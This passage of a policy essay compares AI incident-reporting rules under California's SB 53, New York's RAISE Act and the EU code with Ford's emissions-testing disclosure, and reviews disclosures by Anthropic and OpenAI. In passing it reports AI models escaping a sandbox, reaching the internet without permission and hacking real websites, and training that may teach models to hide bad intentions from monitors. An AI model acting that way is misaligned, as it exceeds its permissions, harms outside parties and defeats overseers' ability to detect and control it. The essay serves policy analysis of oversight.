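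| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not yet in force | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
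| Duty to report a faulty evaluation that harmed nobody | Not expressly | Not expressly | Companies that signed the code must update their report to the AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection for employees who report | Yes, for staff who work on serious risks | Only under general state law | Yes, under the EU's whistleblower directive |
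| Stated reward for self-reporting | None | None | None |

These laws mostly require developers to report incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the kinds that California covers: serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that materializes, a loss of control that leads to injury or major damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The list does not include faulty evaluations. A developer that finds it tested a model with the wrong settings, and so underestimated how much the model could help with a weapon, has no incident to report if nobody has been harmed.

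California's closest provision to an error-reporting rule is what AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls a ban on lying about catastrophic risks. It covers materially false or misleading statements but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A reasonable, honest mistake therefore does not violate the ban, and the law does not expressly require the developer to correct it.

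Repeating the mistake in a new document is riskier. According to Goodwin (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, which it can include in a system card. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Once a developer knows that an old result is wrong, it can't reuse the result in these documents and still claim good faith. A carmaker that knows its old road load is wrong is in the same position when it has to submit one for next year's truck.

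Developers can limit this exposure by keeping their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties, while its older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in 2023. California can penalize a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but probably not for breaking a stricter promise it made elsewhere. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both the framework and the promise.

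California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident to report it. New York allows only 72 hours, but according to Fisher Phillips, that period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred. A company that investigates for months before reaching a conclusion, as Ford did, might therefore find New York's rule easier to meet.

The European code comes closest to covering a faulty evaluation. A developer that signs it must give the AI Office a report on each of its riskiest models and update that report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. One of the code's examples is a development suggesting that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. A doubt about a testing method, like the one at Ford, could therefore require an update even before any result was known to be wrong. But signing is voluntary,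 and the code allows a reasonable time for the update instead of setting a fixed number of days.

None of these laws has an equivalent of EPA's Audit Policy. For most other violations of the AI Act, regulators setting a fine must consider whether the company reported its own violation, but the article on fines for general-purpose models has no such provision. A discount for self-reporting would matter little in the two American states because their fines are small. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, California's largest fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, and New York's fines are hardly larger, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The EU could fine the same company $600 million.

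The public may never hear about a developer's report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law (California Legislature), though officials may share them with the governor, the legislature and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without company names. Similar confidentiality would have spared Ford most of its lawsuits, but buyers would not have known that anyone had questioned its figures.

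### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

The best-documented dispute over a developer's published assessment concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may move faster than anyone can test the results. According to Cotra's summary of Anthropic's policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company has crossed a threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

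In its August 14, 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

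METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read both versions. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators in the private version. METR thought it more informative to call this roughly two than to call it less than two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold.

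The problem was that Anthropic left its doubts about the estimate out of the public version. METR had not found a false figure, since 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, but the two are so close that the doubts mattered more than the number.

METR's own measurement was very uncertain. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. A composite of benchmark scores gave an estimate of about 1.9 times. The same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

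Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Of these cases, this comes closest to an outsider alleging an unreported breach, though the rule was Anthropic's own and crossing the threshold does not in itself break any law. That same week, Anthropic had told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed from current ones.

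Anthropic changed its public position 88 days after the risk report, without conceding that the report had been wrong. It did so in a document for investors, and Ford's disclosure also coincided with a securities filing. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for material misstatements in its registration statement even if they were unintentional, so securities law probably gave Anthropic a stronger reason to be careful than SB 53 did. Securities law may not have been the reason for the change, however, because METR had published its findings five days earlier and Anthropic's models had kept improving since July.

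In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a weak survey of Anthropic's staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the report both as it stood on April 27 and with the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, including a correction to one survey answer. A reviewer with access to the evidence can therefore get an error corrected without legal power, provided that the company wants its approval.

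### Errors that Anthropic found itself

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed mistakes that no outsider is known to have found. The most serious involved its classifiers, programs that are supposed to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so nobody was alerted to dangerous requests.

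Anthropic then had its Claude Sonnet 5 model search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 were tests that deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. That is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders cannot read the transcripts, and the number depends on how well the model recognized dangerous content.

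The fault was in a safeguard, not a test, but Anthropic had assessed itself favorably in February, while the filters were off, and it downgraded that assessment in August. It discovered the problem in April, as Darth Sahara (2026) also reports in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, and made it public about four months later, compared with five months for Ford. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic told any government sooner. If no harm resulted, California's list of incidents would not have required it to.

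The same report covered several training mistakes, which Mowshowitz goes through one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one, Anthropic had repeatedly exposed its models' written reasoning to grading. Evaluators read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model that has earned better grades for harmless-looking reasoning may stop showing those signs. This kind of error can make later safety tests less reliable without changing any published score, much as a wrong coefficient affects every test a laboratory runs with it.

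Anthropic was slower to notice a fault in its test environments. Mowshowitz, an AI industry commentator, writes that in one evaluation a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only when events at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, prompted it to review its old tests.

Members of Congress then asked when Anthropic could first have known. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside firm involved in the tests, had seen anomalies such as unexpected network traffic before July 23. They had already asked this on August 10, and they wrote that Anthropic's reply did not address it. They also asked whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. Whether Ford met EPA's 21-day deadline depends on a similar question about timing.

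### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI's disclosures concern failures of containment, not wrong test results. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26.

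A second pause followed within weeks, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to its November 18 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

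These disclosures are good evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously, because a developer that pauses loses time against its competitors. They are weaker evidence about how it would treat a flawed evaluation. Outsiders might find out about a model that gets onto the internet, because it may leave traces on other people's computers, while the evidence that a benchmark was run with the wrong settings stays inside the company.

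It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the September incident. California's list of reportable incidents does not include internet access alone, but the incident might have qualified if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Because the reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

### Where the comparison with Ford holds

No AI governance author is known to have used Ford's 2019 disclosure as a precedent. The comparison below is therefore original, and nobody in the field has yet had the chance to criticize it.

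Ford had to determine road load by the government's procedure or an equivalent method. No law prescribes how to measure whether a model could help with a weapon or how much it accelerates research. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own thresholds and methods, which they can revise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company changed its thresholds for both automated research and biological weapons between its two 2026 reports. Mowshowitz found that the new biological threshold covered fewer ways in which a model could be dangerous. The greatest difference between the two industries is probably that a carmaker can't redefine road load when a result comes out badly.

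EPA can also repeat a carmaker's test. Similarly, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models and evaluate them since August 2026. SB 53 gives no California agency that power. New York is setting up an office to administer its law, according to Davis Polk, but the office will rely mainly on what developers send it.

Outside testers in the United States have mostly worked by invitation, and their terms have varied. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic kept the right to veto publication of their review, which covered another part of the August report, but made no redactions. By November, Anthropic could redact only non-public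 information, and METR could tell readers where it had done so.

Even the November assessment relied on the company's own data, a weakness it shares with EPA's confirmatory tests. METR used Anthropic's records and interviews with its staff, and did not test the unreleased models itself. If a benchmark score in those records was wrong, METR probably would have carried the error into its estimate. Outsiders can check models already on sale more easily than Ford's customers could check its cars, because anyone can pay for access and run a test without needing a test track. They cannot test a model that a developer keeps for internal use.

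The sanctions for false data differ even more. If a carmaker deceives the EPA, the agency can void the vehicle's certificate and stop its sale. A frontier developer in California needs no approval before it releases a model, so the state has no certificate to void. No AI developer is known to have paid a penalty like Volkswagen's for a misleading evaluation.

California's internal reporting requirements for AI developers go further than any that certification rules imposed on Ford. SB 53 created what the California Legislature calls "enhanced whistleblower protections" and requires large developers to run an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and keep directors informed. Ford set up its Speak Up channel voluntarily, and nobody outside the company knows what it told the employees who used it. But the California channel is for staff whose job is to assess or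 manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a bug in an evaluation may not qualify to use it.

The last difference is how precisely anyone can measure an error. The two teams that tested a Ranger for the truck owners disagreed by several percent, and lawyers could argue about that. METR's alternative estimates from a single set of scores differed by a factor of more than two and a half. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which is a different quantity from either of these. When measurements are this imprecise, a developer can nearly always find a defensible interpretation that supports its published figure, and a regulator would struggle to prove the figure wrong.

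### Voluntary disclosure or a legal duty

People who favor relying on voluntary disclosure can point to the August report, in which Anthropic revealed a good deal that no law had required, some of it embarrassing. Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of such reports, said he had been wrong. Testing methods also change too quickly for a legislature to write them into law. And if every admitted mistake brought a fine, developers might search less for mistakes, the problem Arlen identified for companies in general. On this view, a government should copy EPA's Audit Policy and promise reduced penalties to developers that search for errors and report them promptly.

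Readers of these reports cannot see what the developers left out. Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". The company did not publish its doubts about the factor of two until an outsider had read the private version, and its faulty test environments went unnoticed until a competitor had trouble with its own. Competition also gives developers a reason not to be candid. OpenAI has argued that a developer that slows down alone can lose ground to the others, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A developer that alone admits its errors may lose customers in the same way.

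Supporters of mandatory reporting and outside testing add that leniency encourages disclosure only if staying silent is risky, and in California neither the fine nor the chance of detection is large. OpenAI itself wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues frontier reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

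Developers answer that some of this evidence is dangerous to publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, describing it as information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, so readers have to take the safety argument partly on trust. The danger of publishing evidence is not a reason to withhold it from a regulator. California already accepts confidential summaries about models in internal use, and an agency could receive corrections the same way.

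A better objection is that outside testing might not resolve many doubts. METR had more access than it expected and spent eleven weeks on the assessment, but still could not rule out 1.3 or 3. EPA had far greater powers over Ford, but closed its review without publishing a result. A duty to report every doubt could also overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. Early disclosures under the Audit Policy, for example, mostly concerned paperwork.

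That objection applies more to a broad duty than to a narrow one. A narrow duty could require a developer to tell a regulator, within a fixed number of days, when it has good reason to think that a published evaluation or risk assessment no longer holds. The European code already contains most of this duty, but not the deadline. Reduced penalties for prompt reports would give developers a reason to keep checking, but only if the full penalty were much larger than California's and someone outside the company could find the error.

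A few months of voluntary disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI make it hard to predict how developers would respond. A developer that publishes little about its tests has few public results to correct, so a purely voluntary system can make the most open companies look the most careless.
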